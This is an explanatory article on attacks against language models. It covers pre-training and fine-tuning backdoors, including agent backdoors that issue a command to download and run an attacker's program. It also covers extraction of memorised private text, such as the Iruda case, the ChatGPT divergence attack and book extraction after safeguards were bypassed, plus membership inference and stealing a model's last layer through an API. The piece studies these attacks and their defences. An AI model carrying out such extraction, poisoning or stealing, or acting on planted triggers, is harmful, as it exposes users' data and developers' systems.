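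If 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor a model of any size, the attacker's work stays the same as models grow, while the number of web pages that could carry the poison increases. If attackers instead had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models would be safer because they train on more text. At 0.1%, for example, a model trained on 260 billion tokens would require 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of roughly 1,700 tokens each.

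### Why more clean text did not help

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other. Larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. Their experiments indicate that the second effect isn't needed to offset the first. When they kept model size fixed and varied the amount of clean text fourfold, the result was much the same. They also took snapshots from early, middle and late in the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught each to switch from English to German after a trigger. Four batches of poisoned text were enough each time, although the last snapshot had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

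The fine-tuning experiments covered a wider range. Here the attacker can write some of the examples that turn a model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply if a trigger followed. They varied the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned ones. They fitted this curve to the results:

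success rate = 0.86 × n^(−k), with k = 0.86^β

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. To keep the success rate the same when n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, β must rise by

log(log 100,000 / log 1,000) / log(1 / 0.86) ≈ 3.4

so a hundred times as much data costs the attacker three or four more examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other curves would fit about as well, so this one should not be stretched far beyond the data. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, followed the same pattern. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make it switch to German more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number did depend on the training method. In the smallest dataset, it rose from 20 to 90 when each example was allowed to change the model less.

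At a fixed model size, diluting the poisoned text a hundredfold hardly matters, so the learning efficiency of large models cannot explain why the backdoor survives. A better explanation is that clean text does not contain the trigger, so the loss from training on more of it puts little pressure on the model to unlearn the link between the trigger and the planted behavior.

When poison has no trigger, its share of the training text matters. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share of the pre-training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share, and larger models were more sensitive to the corruption. The share presumably matters because clean and corrupted text train the model toward different predictions for the same inputs.

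Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical reason why so little poison can suffice. They solve a very small model exactly, with a poisoned fraction π of the data and a trigger of strength α, meaning how far it shifts the input. If the model's internal features stay fixed during training, the necessary strength grows as

α ∝ π^(−1/2)

but if the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, it grows only as

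α ∝ π^(−1/4)

Cutting the poison a hundredfold then requires a trigger about three times as strong, rather than ten times. Backdoors are therefore easier to plant than a linear analysis predicts, but the result does not imply that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough, because the trigger must still get stronger as the poisoned fraction shrinks. Experiments on synthetic data and small images confirmed the result, though it is unclear what "strength" would mean when the trigger is a made-up word.

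### What the 250 documents do not prove

In the pre-training experiments, the backdoors only made models produce gibberish or German text. Anthropic limited the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Models learned the one dangerous behaviour, complying with harmful requests, during fine-tuning. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which companies usually collect privately. Nolan (2025) described the risk more broadly in *Fortune*, writing that a few malicious files can teach a model to behave in "unexpected or harmful ways".

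The largest model Souly and colleagues tested was also small by commercial standards. The 520-billion-parameter model in the NIST taxonomy's example has about 40 times as many parameters and about 40 times as much training text. The result may well hold at that size, but they did not test it. They also assumed that the poisoned documents were already in the training set.

Getting them there is a separate problem. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a web page would reach a training corpus. They inserted comments into saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so as not to post anything on real sites. Their estimate has three factors:

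0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for language and quality. At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need to plant only about 6,300. Moderators and spam filters would stop some of these, but the simulation could not measure how many. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account.

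The planted comments were also much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment, averaging 37.5 words against 1,680 tokens, and they were fluent questions and answers. A quality filter would probably remove documents with hundreds of random tokens more often than fluent comments.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A model goes through much more training before it becomes a chatbot. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pre-training on clean text, the switch to German became less reliable, but only slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed in, and they could not establish why. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

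Training directly against the behaviour worked much faster. The researchers trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30 per cent, and a larger set brought Pythia's almost to zero. But the researchers knew the backdoor made the models switch to German, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose the examples so well. Earlier work they cite is inconclusive. Backdoors that produce gibberish survived chat training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while those that produce harmful answers mostly did not.

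### From gibberish to commands

A more serious attack would survive all of this and make an agent act. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands or using tools. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent: examples of chat and tool use, preference tuning for safety, and finally practice on tasks with checkable answers. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine.

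The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user's own request might include. They wrote two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were invented transcripts of an agent responding to the trigger with the command. Declarations were ordinary prose, such as a technical note, describing the command as the correct response to the trigger.

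The table shows results after all the training, with declarations as the poison. It gives the percentage of attempts that produced the command and the percentage of requests that produced it at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | File path, per attempt | File path, once in 32 | Rare string, per attempt | Rare string, once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
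| 1.7 billion | 10.9 | 51.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 50.9 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

The paper's headline figure of roughly 92 per cent is a lenient measure, fair for an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but any single attempt worked only about half the time. The rare string was also much less dependable than its average suggests. In one run of the largest model, 4 per cent of attempts produced the command. If every request had had the same chance, 73 per cent of requests would have produced it at least once in 32 attempts. Only 20 per cent did, because the backdoor worked repeatedly on some requests and never on most.

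Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests. The researchers counted commands in the agents' output but did not run them. A language model checked a sample and judged that 98.5 per cent of the sampled commands from the file-path test would have worked.

Demonstrations did far worse than declarations, reaching 3.2 per cent on the 32-attempt measure with the file path and zero with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a pattern of response but not a belief about which command a situation requires. That might explain why Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They taught models to favour one company over a rival, and after chat training the larger models kept less of the bias. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the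 bias fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Their poison was a set of questions and answers, which resemble demonstrations, and it had no trigger. Neither team tested which of these differences matters.

The agent attack also needed far more poisoned documents. A share of 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the number that produced gibberish. With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues had no successes in five runs. With 2,500, they gave the largest model 32 attempts at each request containing the rare string, and it produced the command at least once for 1.4 per cent of those requests. These were single runs, and results varied widely between runs. For example, the 51.9 per cent in the table averages three runs that ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. The evidence shows that clean chat and agent training cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor, but it does not so far support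 the claim that 250 web pages can make a finished agent run malicious commands.

### A tampered model on a public repository

An attacker can also skip the training text and alter a finished model. Many developers download open models from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one. In July 2023 Mithril Security, a French company, demonstrated the risk with a model it called PoisonGPT. Its engineers edited the parameters of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They then uploaded the altered model under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing. On a standard test involving toxic text, its accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's.

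The trigger was the question about the Moon, not a secret word. A developer who misread the name would have had a model that seemed normal on almost everything else. A cryptographic signature can prevent this kind of substitution by proving that a file came from its stated publisher and has not changed since, but it cannot prove that the publisher's training text was clean.

### How well the defences work

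Ordinary filters already remove most planted text, even though they are not designed to detect attacks. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, they rejected 94.5 per cent of the pages whose planted comments had survived text extraction. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker can make up for losses by planting more. If 250 must survive, for example, a filter has to catch more than 90 per cent of them when the attacker gets 2,500 into the raw text, and more than 99 per cent when the attacker gets 25,000 in.

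Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues found that 1.2 per cent of gibberish poison and 6.7 per cent of the triggers in documents meant to produce unsafe answers survived this rewriting, but 65.3 per cent of false claims that one company was better than another did. Declarations are also fluent prose, so many might survive rewriting, though Hu and colleagues did not test this.

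Developers can also consider where each text came from. Graf and colleagues propose filtering comments separately from the article above them, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time. They did not measure how well these methods work. Choosing reputable sources doesn't fully solve the problem, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens taken from Wikipedia.

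Once a model is trained, a developer can search for the trigger by flagging unusual words in the model's input or by looking for inputs that sharply change its behaviour. Souly and colleagues review such methods but do not test them on their models. Flagging unusual words causes false alarms because real users type odd things, and it would miss a trigger that looks like a plausible file path. Looking for changes in behaviour and clean retraining are both easier if the developer has some idea of what the attacker planted. Clean retraining has the best measured results.

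Hu and colleagues consider checking commands before they run a more practical defence for agents. Whatever the trigger, the harmful command must eventually appear, and the product can then block it, ask the user or run it in an isolated environment. They did not test this defence, and it would not stop a chatbot from giving a false answer it had learned, because there would be no command to check.

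## Chatbots that repeat the private text they were built from

Iruda was a Korean chatbot that played a 20-year-old student called Lee Luda. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). The company had built Iruda from private conversations on KakaoTalk, a messaging app. People had submitted those conversations to two other Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed the feelings in them. The Korea Times (2021) reported that Iruda's answers included app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers. By the time Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021, people were also complaining about its insults to minorities.

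Exactly what Iruda disclosed is less certain. According to Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, Scatter Lab said it had removed names, email addresses, all digits and all English text from the data. If so, Iruda could not have repeated an account number from it. In the interview *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Kim and Chea, 2021), the company's chief executive said that 19 of about 20 disputed screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". However, the company had published a sample of messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it admitted to The Asia Business Daily that its automatic removal of names had missed some.

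South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) on 28 April 2021 for eight violations of data protection law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the commission found that Scatter Lab had trained Iruda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses, contrary to the company's account. Scatter Lab had relied on a clause about "new service development" in the apps' terms, but the commission did not accept this as consent because users could not have guessed that it meant a chatbot. The GitHub sample had been online since October 2019 and contained 1,431 messages with 22 first names and 34 place names.

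The fine came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages Scatter Lab had used. In June 2025, a Seoul court awarded plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each and rejected the argument that the company had disguised the data well enough, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The company has appealed.

### Where Iruda's sentences came from

Iruda selected each reply from a response database instead of composing it. Scatter Lab had filled the database with about 100 million real KakaoTalk sentences from women in their twenties. Any personal detail in a reply therefore probably came from the database, whether or not the model's parameters had also stored it. Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, describes the training and the database separately, and reports that the commission objected to the company sharing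 the database's sentences without first replacing the details that could identify people.

If the private text is in a database, an operator can search for a phone number and delete the sentence that contains it, and the chatbot can never use that sentence again. A model's parameters have no entry to delete, so the only sure remedy, as with a backdoor, is to retrain the model without the message that contained the number.

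Scatter Lab promised in January 2021 to discard both Iruda's database and its model, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. The company also claimed that the model carried no risk of leaks because it stored data as vectors, which are lists of numbers. That may have been nearly true for Iruda, because its model only chose between sentences and could not write one out. But models that compose their own replies also store only numbers, and researchers have recovered long passages of training text from them.

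By August 2021 Scatter Lab was training a new Iruda to say only sentences that were not in its database. It had also asked the app's users for consent again. The new design prevents Iruda from copying a whole sentence, but a sentence it generates can still contain a phone number from the database.

### Why training rewards memorisation

Suppose one message in the training data contains a six-digit door code. A model that knows nothing about the code gives each correct digit a probability of one in ten, so its loss on the code is

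6 × ln 10 ≈ 13.8

A model cannot reduce that figure by learning general English, but storing the code in its parameters brings the figure almost to zero. As with a backdoor, training on the rest of the text then does little to erase the code.

Repetition makes memorisation more likely. If the message appears k times, the code contributes k × 13.8 to the total loss, and each pass through the data adjusts the parameters k times in roughly the same direction. An address on 100 web pages produces 100 of these adjustments in a single pass, while an address in one private message produces one.

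Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, tested how easily a small chatbot would memorise secrets. They had in mind a home assistant that accidentally records its owner reading out a password on the phone, and a company that later trains on the recording. They added ten secrets to 10,000 pairs of messages from conversations about Ubuntu, a computer operating system, so the secrets made up just under 0.1 per cent of the data. Each secret was also a pair, with one five-word sequence as the prompt and another as the reply. After training, they gave the model the prompts and checked whether it produced the matching replies.

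The model repeated the secrets with nearly 100 per cent accuracy when they were random identifiers or ordinary English words. Secrets made of words from the Ubuntu conversations were harder to elicit, presumably because the model had also learned other ways to continue those words. So information that identifies one person, such as an account number, may be the easiest for a model to memorise.

The test favored the attacker, who already knew half of every secret. The model was also tiny by today's standards, and it trained on the same 10,010 pairs many times, so it had many chances to learn each one. A large language model may read most of its training text only once or a few times. The experiment shows that a model can output a secret that is very rare in its training data, but a commercial chatbot would have to be tested separately.

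### What counts as extractable

An attacker without the first half of the secret has a harder task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of memorised text. Write Gen(p) for the text a model generates from a prompt p. A training passage x is extractable if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt such that

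Gen(p) = x

A passage of training text is discoverable if the model reproduces it when prompted with the text that came before it in the training data. The secrets in Henderson's study were discoverable. A complete stranger can obtain only extractable text, which the model can be made to produce by someone without access to the training data. But an ex-partner or colleague may well know how a private message began, and could use that opening to prompt the model for the rest.

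Earlier studies had found that many models could reproduce about 1 per cent of their training data if researchers supplied the preceding 50 tokens or so. Real attacks seemed to recover far less. The best-known one, on OpenAI's GPT-2, had verifiably recovered about 600 passages, or 0.00001 per cent of the training data, which is 100,000 times less. The GPT-2 team had checked its results by hand with Google searches, so Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the attacks were really that weak or whether researchers might have failed to recognise successful ones.

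Nasr and colleagues tested nine open models whose training data anyone can download. They prompted each model with short random snippets of Wikipedia until it had produced a billion tokens. They then searched the training data for the output using a suffix array, an alphabetical index of every position in a text that makes any phrase quick to look up. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. To check that such matches could not be coincidences, they compared a large training set with news articles written after it was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, the longest overlap was 25 tokens, and they doubled that for safety.

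The table shows the results. "Deduplicated" means that the developers removed repeated text before training. The sequences overlap, so one copied passage of 100 tokens counts as 51 sequences.

| Model | Parameters | Share of output that was memorised | Distinct 50-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 3 billion | 0.772% | 1,597,000 |
| RedPajama | 7 billion | 1.438% | 2,900,000 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.160% | 365,000 |
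| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.236% | 445,000 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 billion | 0.220% | 591,000 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.453% | 811,000 |
| Pythia, deduplicated | 1.4 billion | 0.578% | 838,000 |
| Pythia, deduplicated | 6.9 billion | 0.596% | 1,314,000 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.548% | 1,281,000 |

The earlier attack had already worked, and the main difficulty had been checking its results. Within each family, larger models leaked more distinct sequences from their training data. Size is not the only factor, since the smallest Pythia model leaked more than the largest GPT-Neo model.

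Even these counts understate the total. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text from the largest GPT-Neo model, they recovered over 30 million sequences. The model's count eventually passed that of the smaller Pythia model, so a short test can rank two models in the wrong order.

Estimating the total is hard for a reason familiar to ecologists. To count the fish in a lake, they catch and mark N fish, release them, catch K more and see how many of those, L, have marks. The estimate is

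N × K / L

With 1,000 fish in each catch and 100 marked fish in the second, the estimate is 10,000 fish. The method assumes that all fish are equally easy to catch, but a model produces some memorised passages far more often than others. The common passages tend to appear in both samples, which makes the overlap, L, too large and the estimate too low. Nasr and colleagues had more success with a statistical method that estimates how often the next memorised passage will be new, but it also gave estimates that were too low when they had generated too little text. A developer who finds few leaks in a day of testing has learned only about the passages that the model produces easily.

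### Why chat training hid ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT at first looked much safer, because the same kind of prompting made its model at the time, gpt-3.5-turbo, produce about 50 times less training text than any model the researchers had tested before. They then found a way to make it abandon its conversational style and continue text as an untuned model does, which made it produce training text 150 times as often as in normal use. They recovered more than 10,000 verified passages for about $200 in query fees, and estimated that spending more would yield over ten times as many.

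OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers merged several public collections of web text into one of nine terabytes and searched it for 50-token matches with the model's output. This method misses any memorised text that is not in the collection, and every passage it verified was already public. The experiment therefore shows how easily the model could be made to output memorised text, but it can't show how much private text the model contained.

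Nasr and colleagues suspect that chat training had hidden the memorised text. The chance that the model repeats a training passage can be split in two:

P(repeats passage) = P(leaves chat style) × P(repeats passage | leaves chat style)

A chatbot can leak private training text if it stops replying conversationally and then recites a memorized passage. Preference tuning makes the first step very unlikely. It gives the model little reason to change how likely the second step is after the first, because ordinary conversations rarely get that far. Normal tests therefore rarely reveal the passages, although they are still in the model's parameters. An attacker who finds a way to make the model stop replying conversationally has a better chance of extracting them.

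The team told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried. A provider can block one such method fairly easily, but the model still contains the memorised text, which another method could extract.

### Whole books in 2026

By January 2026, researchers had moved on from scattered passages to extracting entire books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models. The researchers first checked whether a model could continue a short passage from the beginning of a book, such as *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. If the continuation was close enough to the original, they tried to recover the rest of the book, though extraction did not always succeed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued the passage when asked directly, while Anthropic's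 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had bypassed their safeguards.

The opening of each book was discoverable text, as defined above, because the researchers supplied the real words that came before it. Anyone with a copy of the book can do the same. After that, the model's own output replaces the book's text as the prompt, so each recovered page helps elicit the next.

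These results should concern novelists more than people who once sent a message on KakaoTalk, because a famous book probably appears in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, while a private message may appear only once. The four models date from 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, but the results show that commercial models still retained long passages well after the ChatGPT attack. Two of the models began reproducing text without any attempt to bypass their safeguards.

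### Finding out whose data trained a model

An attacker may learn something sensitive without recovering any text. If a company trained a chatbot only on conversations from a clinic, proof that someone's messages were in the data would reveal that the person was a patient there. Working out whether particular data was used in training is called membership inference, and people can also use it to check whether a company trained on their data without permission.

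The simplest test relies on the fact that models tend to predict their training text unusually well. Let L(x) be the model's average loss per token on a message x, and L_ref(x) the loss of a second model that has never seen the message. The score is

s(x) = L_ref(x) − L(x)

and the attacker guesses that x was in the training data if s(x) is above some threshold. The second model is there because some messages are easy for anybody to predict. "Happy birthday to you" has a low loss everywhere, so a low loss on it means nothing. But if the target's loss on an odd message is 2.1 and the other model's is 2.9, the difference of 0.8 suggests that the target has seen it before.

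Voice services rarely give out such numbers. In *The Audio Auditor*, Miao, Xue and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to tell, from transcripts alone, whether a speech recogniser had been trained on any recordings of a particular person, even if the test used different recordings of that person. They trained their own speech recognisers on known speakers and compared the transcripts of people who were in the training data with those of people who were not. They then trained a second model to tell the two groups apart by the mistakes in their transcripts.

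For example, a recogniser might turn "that is Kaffar's knife" into "that is calf our's knife". The auditor recorded the missing characters, the extra characters, how close the two sentences were in meaning, the length of the recording and how fast the person spoke. It classified 78.8 per cent of speakers correctly, but only 61.1 per cent when it didn't use the missing and extra characters. Nine recordings per person were enough for it to classify 75.4 per cent correctly.

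The auditor was about 70 per cent accurate on other designs of speech recogniser and other sources of speech. Miao and colleagues also ran a small trial on Apple's Siri and report accuracy of over 80 per cent. Outsiders can't normally check whose voices Apple used to train Siri, so the tests on the researchers' own recognisers are better evidence.

An accuracy of 79 per cent is also less useful when few of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose a service trained on data from 100 people in a town of 10,000, and the auditor is equally accurate for people who are in the data and people who are not. It would correctly identify 79 of the 100, but it would also wrongly flag about 2,100 of the other 9,900. Fewer than 4 per cent of the people flagged would be in the data. The test may help a user who already suspects a company, but someone who scans a whole population will find mostly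 false matches.

### Membership inference on very large models

It is harder to test whether a single message was in the training data when a language model trains on trillions of tokens. A model trained on a message once may predict it only slightly better than a similar message it wasn't trained on. The web also contains many near-copies, so a text can be absent from the training data even though most of its sentences appear there in other documents.

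However, people leave more than one message, and an attacker who has many of them can average the scores. Suppose training messages score higher on average than other messages, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best guess about whether one message was used in training is right 52 per cent of the time. Averaging the scores of n messages reduces the random variation by a factor of √n, so the guess is right 69 per cent of the time with 100 messages and 94 per cent with 1,000.

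Scatter Lab used an average of almost 15,700 messages per person. One person's messages resemble each other, so averaging them helps less than the calculation assumes. Even so, a test that reveals almost nothing about a single message could reveal a lot about its author.

### Cleaning the data before training

The obvious precaution is to remove personal details before training. Programs can find email addresses and phone numbers fairly well because these follow a pattern, but names, nicknames and descriptions are harder. Park notes that it is very difficult in practice to find and remove every piece of personal information in free text, and Scatter Lab's GitHub sample is an example. Aggressive removal also limits what a chatbot can learn, since one trained on text without numbers can't learn much about prices or dates.

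Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data, so that each counts only once in the loss. A suffix array can find exact copies, though building one for trillions of tokens takes a lot of memory and computation. Deduplication should help most with text that appears hundreds of times. It does not protect a door code that appears in a single message, and it may miss an address that appears in a hundred different sentences.

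At both sizes of Pythia, the deduplicated model produced slightly more memorised text than the ordinary one, and slightly more distinct sequences. The comparison covers only two pairs of models and doesn't show the effect on the most heavily repeated passages, which deduplication is meant to address. Even so, providers shouldn't assume that deduplication stops a model from memorising.

### Differential privacy

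Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. The training procedure M is differentially private if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Here ε measures privacy, not the size of a disturbance in a sound. When ε is small, training produces nearly the same range of models with or without any one record, so nobody can learn much about that record from the model. Engineers achieve this by limiting how far each record can move the parameters and adding random noise to every adjustment. They usually accept a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a very small probability of failure.

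The formula also limits membership inference. If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the data, no test can be right more often than

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

Differential privacy limits how often an attacker who starts with even odds can correctly guess whether a particular record was in the training data. The limit is 52 per cent at ε = 0.1 and 73 per cent at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is 99.97 per cent, which is no practical protection, although an actual attack might succeed much less often. A company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε tells its customers very little about how well their data is protected.

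What counts as a record matters just as much. If a secret appears in k records, the guarantee for all of them together weakens from ε to k × ε. Ten copies at ε = 0.1 have the same protection as one copy at ε = 1. For someone with thousands of messages in the data, protecting each message separately guarantees almost nothing, so the provider has to treat everything from that person as one record. This requires more noise, and it still doesn't cover the person's address if it appears in a friend's message.

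Noise also makes the model worse at recalling useful facts. If a door code and the name of a village's only doctor each appear once in the training data, the training program suppresses both because it has no way to distinguish them. Limiting each record's influence takes extra computing. As early as 2017, Henderson and colleagues recommended that chatbot developers look into differential privacy and automatic anonymisation.

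### Filters on the output

A filter can compare each reply with an index of the training text and block any reply that matches. A provider can add this filter to an existing product without retraining the model. However, the provider must keep a searchable copy of the training data, which attackers could steal, and the check delays every reply.

It is hard to choose how long a match with the training text must be before a filter blocks the reply. A 50-token minimum would stop someone from copying out a chapter but would miss phone numbers, which are only a few tokens long. A five-token minimum would catch phone numbers but also block common phrases such as "thank you very much for your help". A separate filter for phone number patterns would help, but it would also block public numbers such as the local hospital's. Replies that paraphrase or translate the original can pass an exact-match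 filter whatever its minimum length.

A filter can even make membership inference easier. If a chatbot refuses to repeat a paragraph that a user supplies but repeats similar ones, the user can infer that the paragraph is in the index.

Nasr and colleagues warn against training and deploying language models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards. A company that wants its chatbot to answer questions about private records can often leave them out of training and keep them in a database, where the chatbot can look up only what the person asking is entitled to see. Iruda's database had no such restriction, and any of the chatbot's 750,000 users could receive a sentence from it. But a database can at least have access rules, and its owner can delete a record on request.

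## Copying a model by asking it questions

A model's answers can reveal the model itself as well as the text it trained on. An attacker can copy a simple model just by solving equations based on its answers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) did this to models hosted by Amazon. Amazon sold predictions through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

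### Three answers for three unknowns

Imagine a spam filter that looks at two things: the number of links in a message, x₁, and the number of times the message uses the recipient's name, x₂. It multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b called the bias, and turns the total into a probability p with the logistic curve. Anyone can reverse that last step:

ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

An attacker who knows neither the weights nor the bias sends three messages.

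| Links | Uses of the name | Probability of spam | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.9% | b = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | w₁ + b = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 18.2% | w₂ + b = −1.5 |

So w₁ is 2, w₂ is −0.5, and the attacker has copied the whole filter. If the filter blocks any message it scores above 50 per cent, the attacker can work out without another query that a message with one link will get through if it uses the recipient's name three times.

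A model with d weights and a bias has d + 1 unknowns, and exact answers to d + 1 different inputs are nearly always enough to solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts and copied them through the public interface. Copying an Amazon model that read handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

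If the filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", the attacker no longer has equations to solve and must search for the points where the result changes. For some types of model this took up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs.

A large language model is a much harder target because it has billions of unknowns and its equations are not linear. The attacker would also need to know the model's internal design, which companies usually keep secret. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists this knowledge as a requirement for equation-solving attacks.

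### The last layer of a language model

One part of a language model is linear, however. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used it to recover exact information about commercial models. The last step of such a model is

z = W × g(p)

where g(p) is the hidden vector, a list of h numbers that the model has computed from the prompt p. W is a table of parameters with one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns. The result, z, is a list of scores, one per token, which the model then converts into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, while h, the model's width, is between 4,096 and 8,192 in Meta's open LLaMA models.

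For example, suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and h is 2, and two prompts produce the scores (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). A third prompt produces (3, 2, 5, 4), which is three times the first list plus twice the second. Every further list will also be a mixture of the first two, because the model computes each list from only two hidden numbers. The attacker can't see those numbers but can find h by counting how many lists are linearly independent. This count is the rank of the stacked lists, and it stops growing at h.

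On Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the rank rose with each query up to about 2,048 and then stayed there. Rounding errors blur the count, so the researchers looked for a sudden drop in the size of the independent components. For five of the six open models they tested, the estimate was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768 but turned out to use only 757 dimensions.

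The same stack of answers reveals W, but only up to a linear change. If G is any invertible h × h table, then

(W × G) × (G⁻¹ × g(p)) = W × g(p)

so a model with W × G as its last layer and suitably adjusted hidden vectors gives exactly the same scores. The answers don't show which of these models is the real one.

No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let developers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, to make the model favour or avoid them. An attacker can raise a token's score enough to bring it into the top five, then subtract the known bias. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary recovers the full list. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on five models.

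| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. But *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same leak and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, at a cost of less than $1,000.

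The attack recovers only the last layer, which is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, that layer has about 131 million of the 7 billion parameters, a little under 2 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the one before it. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Someone who has only a chat window cannot run the attack, because the window shows the chosen words without their scores and doesn't let them add a bias. They could estimate each word's probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often that word comes first. But measuring a probability of 1 per cent to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10,000 attempts, and most words in the vocabulary are far less likely than that.

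### Distillation through ordinary conversation

Someone with only chat access to a model can copy what it does. In distillation, a developer collects the replies of a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to make those replies more likely. The loss is the same as in pre-training, with the teacher's replies as the text to predict. It doesn't involve the teacher's parameters, so the two models can differ in size, vocabulary and design.

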